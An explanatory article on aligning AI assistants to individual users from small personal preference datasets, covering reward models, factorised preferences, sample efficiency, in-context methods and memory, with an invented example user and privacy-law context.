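# Aligning AI assistants to individual users from small personal datasets under privacy law

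## What it means to align an assistant to one person

A language model is a program that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. An AI assistant is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer questions and carry out instructions. Alignment is the part of that further training that fits the answers to what people want. Developers have mostly done this once for everybody, so every user starts from the same defaults. Personalised alignment adapts the model's behaviour to one person's preferences instead.

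*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines a personalised language model by the probability it computes. An ordinary model computes $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$, the probability of the next word given the words before it, while a personalised one computes $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$, which also depends on the user, $U_i$. The definition doesn't specify how the model takes the user into account. The system may place a few lines of notes before the conversation, or a developer may change the model's parameters.

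### Training on pooled preferences

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that follow a model's first pass over a large body of text: imitation of good answers, practice on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, and preference training. Preference training deals with what no program can check, which is largely the style of an answer. It uses comparisons, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a user preferred. This sort of data works in large part because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

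The developer then needs scores for answers that nobody has compared. A reward model supplies them: it scores an answer by how much a person will probably like it. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probabilities. For each comparison, training reduces $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the chosen answer scores much higher and large when the rejected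 answer does. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this recipe to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking even four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, so the data contained at least about 200,000 comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues state that the resulting model mostly reflects the preferences of the contractors and researchers.

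Although InstructGPT learned from a narrow group of labellers, contractors who had supplied no training data preferred its answers at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models also predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers inside it. Both groups came from the same vendors, so these results are limited evidence about the wider public, but people do seem to share much of what they want from an answer.

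### What the average hides

A pooled preference score cannot distinguish a population with divided preferences from one that is nearly indifferent. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the pooled choices give directness a lead of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, and the reward model applies that lead to everyone. The lead would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the direct answer six times in ten.

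Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooling different people's preferences ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The score depends on how often people prefer an option, not on how much it matters to them. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users each gain 0.1 units of benefit when the chatbot omits the grant, and 20% each gain a full unit when it includes it. Including the grant yields an average of 0.2 units per user and omitting it yields 0.08, but users prefer omitting it by four to one.

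*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes a single reward model as the portrait of a "mythical user". It measures the resulting loss by dividing the best average benefit that any one model could give a population by what the trained model gives it. This ratio depends on a number $\beta$, which sets how closely people's choices follow their real preferences. At $\beta = 5$, a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best 99% of the time. Even then, if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average. Standard preference training can do much worse, while another pooling method comes close to the limit, so some of the loss comes from the training method and some from pooling itself. These are worst cases over all conceivable populations and do not estimate the loss in any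 real one. The paper also notes that the loss would disappear if each person repeated every comparison enough times to reveal their own preferences. This is the mathematical argument for personal data, but it requires a great many repetitions.

Some differences between people never reach the reward model. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparison samples from more than 6,400 annotators, a far broader pool than InstructGPT's. They asked three to five people to judge each sample and kept the three judgments that agreed most. If those three were still far apart, they discarded the sample, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This filtering makes sense for a general reward model, but it removes evidence of how people differ.

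The candidate answers a user chooses between can also be too narrow. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed 15,000 people in five countries sets of answers written to reflect different values, then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers clustered around secular and individualist values and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. A grieving user who wants an answer that speaks to her faith cannot record that preference if both candidates are secular.

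### How small is small

A personal dataset is everything the system has learned from one user: choices, ratings, conversations and stored notes. It is tiny if it holds roughly 5 to 50 comparisons, or a few dozen conversations. Paid research participants often supply about that much or somewhat more. The table compares one tiny dataset with four public collections: HelpSteer3; HH, an early set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic; PRISM, which gathered conversations about values; and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues released.

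| Dataset | Comparisons in all | People | Median per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | unknown |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 19 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | over 6,400 | not given |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 67 |
| One invented user, Nora | 15 | 1 | 15 |

Nora lives in Ireland. She has had 20 conversations with her assistant and compared 15 pairs of its answers, usually picking the shorter one. She falsely believes that a week of drinking only fruit juice clears toxins from the body. She once mentioned, while asking about something else, that she has diabetes. The HelpSteer3 dataset has about 2,700 times as many comparisons as Nora has made, and her data is too limited to train a reward model from scratch. Methods for small data therefore start with what the system has already learned from other people's choices.

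### Four things a system might fit

"Nora's preferences" could mean several things, and a system that fits one of them well may miss another entirely.

The easiest thing to fit is style, which includes an answer's length, tone, formality and technical level. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this from fitting a person's values or ideology, and from remembering facts about her. Nora's preference for short answers is a matter of style, while her diabetes is a fact that affects what a good answer contains, whether or not she has a preference about it.

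Stable values are commitments that a person would still recognise as her own next year, such as a religious outlook or a strong concern for privacy. Nora's fifteen choices depend mostly on length, so they reveal almost nothing about her stable values. A system that inferred her values from this record would be guessing from data about people who seem similar to her.

Momentary wants depend on the situation, so Nora may have picked a short answer because she was on a bus. Gârbacea expects communication style, expertise and fields of interest to be fairly steady, and urgency, appetite for risk and the wish for detail to vary with the situation. Nora's click is hard to classify this way, because she would have made the same choice whether she has a steady taste for brevity or just didn't want detail at that moment.

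A user's long-term interests are what would be good for her, judged by the goals she would hold on reflection. Nora might enjoy an answer that encourages her juice week, but because she has diabetes, she has a strong interest in hearing that it could harm her. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) draws on economists' distinction between stated preferences, which are what people say they want, and revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour implies. It warns that ratings, rephrased questions and conversation length may track immediate satisfaction and diverge from a user's goals. Kirk and colleagues likewise do not assume that a personalised model gives its user what she would endorse on reflection.

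The Bradley–Terry formula cannot separate these. It gives each answer a single score, which combines whatever influenced Nora's choice, whether taste, principle, hurry or good sense.

### The case for and against

The argument for personalising follows from what is lost by pooling people's preferences, and Gârbacea makes it most strongly. The losses compound. If 60% of people side with the majority on each of three independent questions of style, only about 22% side with it on all three, and everyone else gets a default that is wrong for them on at least one. People far from the typical annotator in language, culture or education lose most. Gârbacea also sees a gain in autonomy, since users who set their own preferences no longer have to accept someone else's, and in convenience, since they need not repeat the same instructions in every conversation. She answers the objection that present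 assistants already satisfy hundreds of millions of people by arguing that users have never seen the alternative and so cannot know what they are missing. Her answer is fair, but it doesn't show that they are missing much. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the experimental results mixed. Some studies find that personalised methods do better, while others find that unpersonalised ones often match or beat them.

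Kirk and colleagues link several risks of personalization to its benefits. A useful assistant can lead its user to rely on it too much, and one that seems to understand her can lead her to share private information she might otherwise have kept to herself. A model that adapts to her opinions can repeat them back to her, and across a whole society that may deepen political division. The people whom the defaults serve worst have to do the most work to correct them. The risks also depend on how the system gathers its data. Kirk and colleagues expect more profiling and intrusion when it silently infers traits from conversation, and more reinforcement of a user's existing leanings when it relies on her explicit ratings.

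Gârbacea addresses two further objections, about accountability and manipulation. If every user's model behaves differently, outsiders will struggle to audit any of them. And a system that has learned a person's values, biases and weak points has what it needs to exploit that person. On manipulation, Gârbacea replies that uniform models also manipulate people, by making them more alike. This stretches the word "manipulate". A shared default may impose a norm on Nora, but it does so without using anything learned about her, and the objection was about using that information.

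Gârbacea's better answer, which also addresses the worry about audits, is to limit what may vary. Tone, length, format and level of expertise can follow the user freely. Value-laden and sensitive subjects need safeguards, including being open about what the system has inferred and letting the user correct it. Factual accuracy and safety-critical information stay the same for everyone. Nora would then get short answers that are still accurate about juice. But the stated rationale fits her case badly, because Gârbacea reserves uniform treatment for behaviour with effects beyond the user, and a false answer about Nora's diet would mainly hurt Nora. Here the rule rests instead on Nora's long-term interest, which somebody has to judge.

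Kirk and colleagues propose drawing such lines in three tiers, where no lower tier may override a higher one. Law sets the outer limit, companies add their own restrictions within it, and users choose freely within what remains.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the main law on data about people in the European Union. It covers personal data, which is any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. Nora's 15 comparisons are personal data as long as the company can connect them to her, and so is any guess the system makes about her, even a wrong one. Most of the Regulation's duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. For a consumer assistant, the controller is normally the company that offers it. Nora is the data subject, the person whom the data concern.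 Her single remark about diabetes is health data, which the Regulation protects more strictly than her taste for short answers. Using her record to evaluate or predict things about her can amount to profiling, as the Regulation defines it.

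## How much a few choices reveal about a person

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if Nora was equally likely to pick either answer. Her 15 comparisons can therefore tell apart at most $2^{15}$, or 32,768, kinds of people, which is too few to set the thousands of numbers in a reward model independently.

### Why 15 choices cannot train a reward model

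A typical reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score as a weighted sum of that list. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Suppose a developer fits only the 4,096 weights to Nora's 15 choices. Each choice requires one particular weighted sum to be positive. With 15 requirements and 4,096 weights, a solution almost always exists, even if Nora chose by tossing a coin. A perfect fit to her choices is therefore no evidence that the model has learned anything about her. The developer could also change the weights in at least 4,081 independent ways without affecting any of the 15 predictions, and any of these changes could alter the prediction for a sixteenth pair.

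In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model trained only on one simulated user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy.

### Placing a person on shared features

Factorised reward models split the score into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one person:

$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

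Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The shared features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_J$ are dimensions of taste learned from many users, and the weights $w_{u,1}, \dots, w_{u,J}$ measure how much user $u$ cares about each. $J$ is small, often below ten. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the user prefers answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(w_u \cdot d)$, where $d$ is A's features minus B's. If A is one unit shorter and half a unit more formal, and Nora's weights are 1.2 for brevity and −0.4 for formality, then A scores 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 higher than B, and she picks it 73% of the time.

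LoRe takes this idea from recommender systems, which predict what someone will think of a film from the ratings of people with overlapping tastes. It starts from an existing reward model and keeps the model's 4,096-number embedding fixed. A single matrix converts the embedding into a few basis scores, which are the shared features. Training adjusts the matrix and each training user's weights on these scores together, to make the users' actual choices as probable as possible. Each person's weights are non-negative and add up to one, so LoRe describes everyone as a blend of the basis scores. For a new user, it freezes the matrix and fits only the weights.

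Bose and colleagues used LoRe to predict the choices of 1,000 simulated newcomers from nine comparisons each. It predicted 93.3% of further choices correctly, against 86.4% for a single shared reward model. The test was favourable because the simulated users really were blends of ten scoring models. On PRISM, which has real participants, newcomers supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average, and LoRe reached 71.0% against 61.0%. A ten-point gain from so few comparisons would be remarkable. However, when Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reran LoRe on PRISM in *One Adapts to Any*, it reached only 63.0%, slightly below the 64.4% of a model that ignored who the user was, so the PRISM gain is doubtful.

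Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF, for Personalization via Reward Factorization. It works as follows:

1. Many users judge the same pairs of answers. Their choices go into a table with one row per user and one column per pair.
2. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of two thin ones, gives a first guess at the user weights and the features.
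3. A neural network learns to compute the features from the text, and training then refines features and weights together. A penalty on large weights keeps this stable. Without one, the system could double every feature and halve every weight without changing any prediction.
4. For a new user, the network stays fixed and only the weights remain to be found. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no false optima for the fitting to get stuck in.

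The first step is hard to carry out. In PRISM, each participant held their own conversations, so no two people judged the same pair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the judgments of 50 participants for each pair. The roughly 110,000 simulated judgments still covered only about 3% of the table.

A developer who can pay for a fixed number of judgments must also decide how many people to collect them from. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error over the whole population. With $m$ raters who give $n$ judgments each, the bound depends on

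$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(\ell \mid H)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid H])\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error on one judgment and $H$ is the rater. The first term inside the brackets is the variation within each person, which more judgments per rater reduce. The second is the variation between people, which only more raters can offset. With a fixed group of raters, some uncertainty remains even if each of them judges answers forever. For a fixed budget, the bound is tightest when every judgment comes from a freshly drawn rater. That is an argument for breadth, though it doesn't mean that one judgment is enough to work out anybody's weights. Barreto and colleagues also show that if everyone agrees, modelling people separately gains nothing and may require more data.

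### What one comparison is worth

Five weights are far fewer than 4,096, but 15 choices still determine them only loosely. Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows down an unknown number. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth, is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. For a Bradley–Terry choice, the information about weight $j$ is

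$$I_j = p(1-p)\,d_j^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user picks A and $d_j$ is the difference between the two answers on feature $j$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest at an even choice, where it equals one quarter, so the comparison then contributes a quarter of the squared feature difference. If Nora would pick A 95% of the time, the factor falls below 0.05, because her answer is nearly always the one the system expected.

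If 15 comparisons are spread evenly over five independent features, and each comparison varies one feature by one unit, each feature gets three comparisons. The information about each weight is then 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 1.15. A weight of 1 is a noticeable taste, enough to turn an even choice into a 73% one. With a standard error of 1.15, the estimate for someone with that weight would have the wrong sign nearly one time in five. A standard error of 0.25 requires information of 16, or 64 comparisons per feature and 320 in all.

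Larger differences between the two answers make a choice more informative, up to a point. While the choice stays close to even, information grows with the square of the difference, so a difference of two units gives four times as much as a difference of one. For someone whose weight is 1, a difference of one unit gives information of 0.20, two units give 0.42, and four units give only 0.28, because by then the choice is nearly certain. The best difference for this person is about 2.4 units. A pair can also vary several features at once. Sixteen balanced pairs that differ by one unit on all five features could bring each standard error down to about 0.5, provided the choices stay near even.

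A prior is what the system assumes about a person before she makes any choices. If other users' weights on a feature have a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing this provides $1/0.5^2 = 4$ units of information, more than five times what three unit comparisons provide. The table combines the two aids and treats every choice as nearly even.

| | Information per weight after 15 comparisons | Standard error | Comparisons needed for 0.25 |
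|---|---|---|---|
| One-unit contrasts, no prior | 0.75 | 1.15 | 320 |
| Two-unit contrasts, no prior | 3 | 0.58 | 80 |
| One-unit contrasts, prior | 4.75 | 0.46 | 240 |
| Two-unit contrasts, prior | 7 | 0.38 | 60 |

In the third row, Nora's own choices supply only 16% of the information about her. The prior makes the estimate much better, but it also means the estimate is based mostly on other people.

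PReF's penalty on large weights acts as a prior centred on zero, while Cai and colleagues learn a better centre. During training, their system repeatedly takes a few of one user's choices, adjusts the weights by a single step, and tests them on that user's remaining choices. It then moves the shared starting point so that a single step from there will predict such choices better. For new PRISM users, this learned starting point raised accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) treats a newcomer's weights as uncertain rather than estimating a single value for each. On two datasets, it predicted newcomers' choices better than LoRe and PReF, even with only one comparison from each newcomer. One comparison provides at most one bit of information, so most of that accuracy must have come from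 earlier users' data.

### Choosing the next question

If the first ten pairs have all tested Nora's taste for short answers, the eleventh should test something else. PReF keeps a running total of the information from past comparisons in a matrix $H$ that covers every combination of features. It scores a candidate pair by $\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}$, which is large when the two answers differ along a combination that past comparisons gave little information about. It then generates one answer that scores high on that combination and one that scores low. For Nora, the two answers might be equally long but differ in formality. In simulation, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

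Another approach compares the newcomer directly with earlier users. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of app screens that language models had designed. Any two people agreed on only about 62% of the pairs. Peng and colleagues treated each person in turn as a newcomer and described that person as a weighted mixture of the other 19. The weights start equal, and each answer raises the weights of the people who would probably have given it. The system chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the mixture.

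Eight such questions raised accuracy from 61.12% to 62.05%. A general screen evaluator with no access to the 20 people's judgments reached 56.46%, so the other users' data added about five times as much accuracy as the newcomer's own answers. Eight answers on a four-point scale can hold up to 16 bits, and picking out one person among 19 takes only 4.2, so the number of bits was probably not the obstacle. More likely, none of the 19 was a close match, or the answers were too noisy to reveal one. In a follow-up with 12 new people, screens the system picked won 60.35% of their comparisons with other methods' screens. But the study did not include a version that kept the weights equal, so how much the eight answers contributed to that result is unknown.

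Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, proposed skipping questions that past choices have already settled. A separate model scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality. The difference in scores between the chosen and rejected answers shows what the user gave up and what she got for it. Suppose Nora once accepted an answer that was one point less complete in exchange for two points of conciseness, and another time picked the clearer of two otherwise equal answers. Adding the two differences implies that she would also accept an answer that is one point less complete, two points more concise and clearer, so the system doesn't need to ask her. All the differences that past choices imply form what the paper calls a preference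 cone. The system uses the cone to drop any candidate answer it can confidently rank below another, then asks about the pair on which the remaining possible weightings of the five qualities disagree most.

With the same number of questions, the method improved win rates by one to two percentage points over standard training in most tests. A language model stood in for the user, so these results do not show how well the method works when people choose inconsistently. That could matter because the system discards any new choice that contradicts everything already in the cone, so a careless early choice could lead it to reject later, more considered ones.

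### A trial with 28 volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on people. Its features came from 84 simulated users, each with two traits drawn from seven scales such as length, formality and humour. Each of 28 volunteers saw two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the volunteer's weights. In the last 15 pairs, one answer came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and the other was a revision of that answer, which PReF had selected from a large pool to suit the volunteer. The volunteers did not know that the two halves differed.

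Participants preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent judgments, which suggests that the benefit varied widely between people. A breakdown of 25 participants supports this, with some preferring the personalised answer almost every time and others close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that seven scales may have been too few to capture what the indifferent group cared about.

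The result is encouraging because GPT-4o had already been trained on pooled preferences. But the volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering, who may share tastes that the average user lacks. The trial also had no condition in which PReF chose revisions to suit the group's average taste. If most of the volunteers liked concise and confident answers, for example, a single fixed style might have won nearly as often. The whole procedure beat GPT-4o's default 67% of the time, but the trial did not measure how much of that gain came from adapting to each volunteer.

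### What happens to an unusual user

The prior that rescues the typical user works against an atypical one. Suppose that people on average give longer answers a weight of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that Nora's true weight is −0.5. Only about one person in 44 would dislike length that much. Three comparisons about length supply 0.75 units of information, against 4 from the prior, so the typical estimate is

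$$\frac{0.75 \times (-0.5) + 4 \times 0.5}{4.75} \approx 0.34$$

The system would keep ranking longer answers higher for her. Even if all 15 of her comparisons were about length, the estimate would still be just above zero, and the system would have learned nothing about the other four features. If her comparisons were spread evenly across all five features, she would need to make about 80 for her own choices to outweigh everyone else's.

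LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so it can represent someone who dislikes what one basis score rewards only if another basis score rewards the opposite. If no training user had that taste, such a score may not exist, and further comparisons will not create one.

Cai and colleagues tried to help these people by giving extra weight in training to users whose choices the model predicted badly. The extra weight made little difference, as accuracy for the worst-served tenth of newcomers in PRISM was 37.9% with it and 37.2% without it. Both figures are below the 50% that guessing would give. Some of this shortfall is bad luck, because the lowest scores on a short test always include people for whom the model happened to miss. If everyone's test had ten pairs and the model were right 65% of the time for each person, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37%. We therefore can't tell from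 this experiment how many people the shared features fail to describe.

### Whether the other users are varied enough

Shared features can describe only the differences that earlier users displayed. If every earlier user valued warmth and jokes equally, the system could learn only the combined value of the two from their choices. It could not represent a newcomer who wants warmth without jokes, however many questions it asked her.

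Kang turns this concern into a theorem. Users keep arriving with prompts, and the system ranks the possible answers to each. Its regret is the user's true score for the best answer minus their true score for the answer the system ranked first. Kang calls a population diverse enough if any error in the shared features that would change someone's best answer also changes what users choose, so that the error can be detected from the data. This is guaranteed if the users' weights span every feature, which means that no combination of features leaves all users indifferent. The weights in the example don't span every feature, because all the users are indifferent to swapping a unit of warmth for a unit of jokes.

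If the population is diverse enough, a learner that always acts on its current best fit has a total regret that stays below a fixed limit. When it learns from stored data instead, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret below $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Without enough diversity, every learner in a broad class can face a case in which its total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

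The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, or its extension to more than two answers, with weights that never change. It also assumes that each user's best answer beats the runner-up by at least some fixed margin on practically every prompt. Without that margin, two nearly equal answers could keep changing places as the estimates shift. The possible models must form a compact set, which roughly means that their parameters are bounded and the set includes its own limits. Otherwise, rival models could come ever closer to matching users' choices while still recommending different answers, and no fixed amount of data would rule them all out. Finally, the theorem assumes a finite set of users who keep coming back, so it does not cover a newcomer who makes 15 choices. Kang's main simulation had ten users and 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 choices per person.

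These assumptions may matter more than the diversity condition. Kang's result for stored data, as stated, requires only the compact set and the margin, and together those two seem to guarantee diversity. If a rival set of features leaves everyone's scores almost unchanged, the margin ensures that it recommends the same answers, so no user is worse off. Diversity could then fail only where the margin or the compactness also fails, so the bad case in the theorem would fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The problem with warmth and jokes remains, because it follows directly from how factorised models represent people.

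### How steady people's choices are

These calculations treat a person's weights as fixed and her choices as noisy measurements of them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how noisy those measurements are. Ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better.

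This inconsistency limits how accurately any system can predict a person's choices. If someone picks her favourite of two answers with probability $p$, independently each time, she agrees with herself with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 68% corresponds to $p = 0.8$, so even a system that knew her leanings perfectly would predict only about 80% of her choices, or fewer if some pairs are much closer than others. This ceiling is approximate because it comes from only ten people, but it suggests that the 65% or so that the best methods reach on PRISM is better than it looks. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for this randomness, but not for weights that change from one day to the next. If Nora's weights change like that, more comparisons would give a more precise average of her moods without predicting what she wants today.

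People's choices look far more consistent when they can see what they chose before. Peng and colleagues showed 13 of their participants their earlier choices on the most divisive pairs and asked them to explain each one. Participants were free to change their minds but kept 92.7% of the choices. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that sticking with a choice in this way is weak evidence of a stable preference. Fifty people picked the better of two AI answers and then justified their choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, the page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. The texts were unfamiliar and the page showed only one answer, so people may hold firmer views on matters they care about. Still, when Nora explains a choice afterward, she may just describe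 whatever is in front of her, and if a system asks her to confirm its guess about her taste, she may say yes even if the guess is wrong.

Errors do the most damage where the two answers are close. Wu trained reward models on pooled comparisons after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the clearest cases left the models' preferences largely intact, while reversing the closest ones nearly destroyed them. By the Fisher formula, close choices are also the most informative for a given feature difference. A system that picks the most informative questions will therefore tend to ask those people answer least consistently.

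## Adapting through examples, written profiles and personal parameters

A system that can predict which of two answers Nora would pick still needs a way to give her better answers. With factorised rewards, it can generate many candidates and show her the highest-scoring one. It can also use her data more directly, by putting her past choices in the prompt, keeping written notes about her, or changing some of the model's parameters.

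### Past choices in the prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. To use it for Nora, the system stores the text of her comparisons and pastes it in front of each new question, with each answer labeled as chosen or rejected. This needs no training specific to her, but it makes every prompt longer. If a typical answer is 250 words, her 15 comparisons add at least 7,500 words for the model to process each time she asks something.

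An ordinary assistant has had little practice at inferring tastes from such a list. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, trained a model to do it. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimization, and its training repeats one exercise with many different users:

1. Pick a user and put a few of that user's comparisons in the prompt.
2. Add a further question with two answers that the same user has judged, without revealing the choice.
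3. Adjust the model's parameters so that it favours the answer the user chose.

The adjustment depends on how far the model has moved toward the chosen answer $y_w$ and away from the rejected answer $y_l$, compared with a frozen earlier copy of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Training minimises $\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$, where the setting $\beta$ fixes a target for the gap $h$, so widening the gap beyond that target increases the loss. The same model then writes the answers, and FSPO needs no separate reward model. In one variant, the model first writes a short description of the user from the examples, then answers with that description in its context.

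Singh and colleagues found no suitable public collection of real people's everyday preferences, so they had language models generate more than a million. The part covering general questions has 1,500 invented people, each of whom started as an age, a region and a gender. This leaves most choices open, such as whether the person wants vegan recipes or a steakhouse. When the description didn't settle a choice, the procedure picked an answer at random and added a line to the description to explain it. After these additions, a model judging on the person's behalf gave much more consistent verdicts, with its average uncertainty falling from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly the difference between a 66–34 split and a 97–3 split. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that real people are much less consistent.

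The table shows how often a language model, judging on behalf of an invented user, preferred each method's answers to those of the same small model without personalisation.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| User's examples in the prompt, no extra training | 63.2% |
| Preference training on everyone's data, no examples from the user | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a generated description | 90.3% |
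| Original model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

With eight examples in the prompt, FSPO won 82.6% of the time, about 33 points above an even split. Training that ignored the user accounts for 22 of those points. FSPO won 65.7% with one example and 72.1% with four, so it needed more than four to beat training that ignored the user.

Singh and colleagues then tried the model on 50 people recruited through Prolific. Each made nine comparisons, which went into the prompt, and then judged pairs of answers to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained only to imitate answers 72.3% of the time. The first figure is close to the 67% from PReF's trial, and these participants came from several continents instead of two universities. But neither of the other models had gone through FSPO's preference training,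 and the table shows how much such training can achieve without any information about the user. The study therefore doesn't show how much the nine comparisons contributed. It also kept the competing answers to about the same length, format and number of viewpoints, a sensible control that nevertheless excluded the kind of preference that is easiest to learn, such as Nora's taste for brevity.

FSPO also predicted 82.8% of held-out choices in PRISM, compared with 61.7% for training on pooled preferences. Other methods reach about 65% there, and people's inconsistency suggests a ceiling of roughly 80%, so the result needs independent replication.

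### Whether the model reads the labels

A model can use a person's examples without learning what she preferred. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with small reward models that read four of a simulated user's comparisons before scoring two new answers. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the four comparisons without changing the text. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other new answer, so a model that had learned from the labels should have reversed its prediction. But 85.95% of the originally correct predictions stayed the same.

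The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, adding them raised accuracy on the training questions from 48% to 97%, yet accuracy on new questions was only 53%. Something in the examples evidently helped the models memorise the training data, and Wang and colleagues suspect it was the subject matter of the user's past questions. If several of Nora's comparisons concern diets, such a model might favour answers that suit people who ask about diets, whether she had picked the cautious answers or the enthusiastic ones.

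The experiment shows that the labels had little influence, but not directly that topics took their place. Where accuracy on new questions is 53%, most correct predictions could have been guesses, so they may have contained nothing about the user to reverse. Large assistants may also use labels better than models with a billion parameters or fewer. Still, explicitly instructing the models to use the labels didn't reliably help. The share of reversed predictions rose from 7% to 9% on one dataset and fell from 21% to 8% on another. FSPO learns from many users' comparisons in much the same way as these reward models, so it needs the same test.

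### How memory works

A written profile replaces the raw choices with statements such as "prefers short answers". The product feature that keeps these statements between conversations is usually called memory, and it has four stages. A language model extracts what seems worth keeping from a conversation, and the system stores these notes as text. When the user asks something new, the system scores the stored notes against the question, retrieves the best ones and inserts them in the prompt. If the profile is short, the system can skip retrieval and insert everything.

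Retrieval can score notes in several ways. BM25, a standard search formula, counts the words that a note shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search compares the embeddings of the two texts, so it can find a note that covers the same subject in different words. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a scorer that considers the records together. Training rewards selections that make a known good answer more probable.

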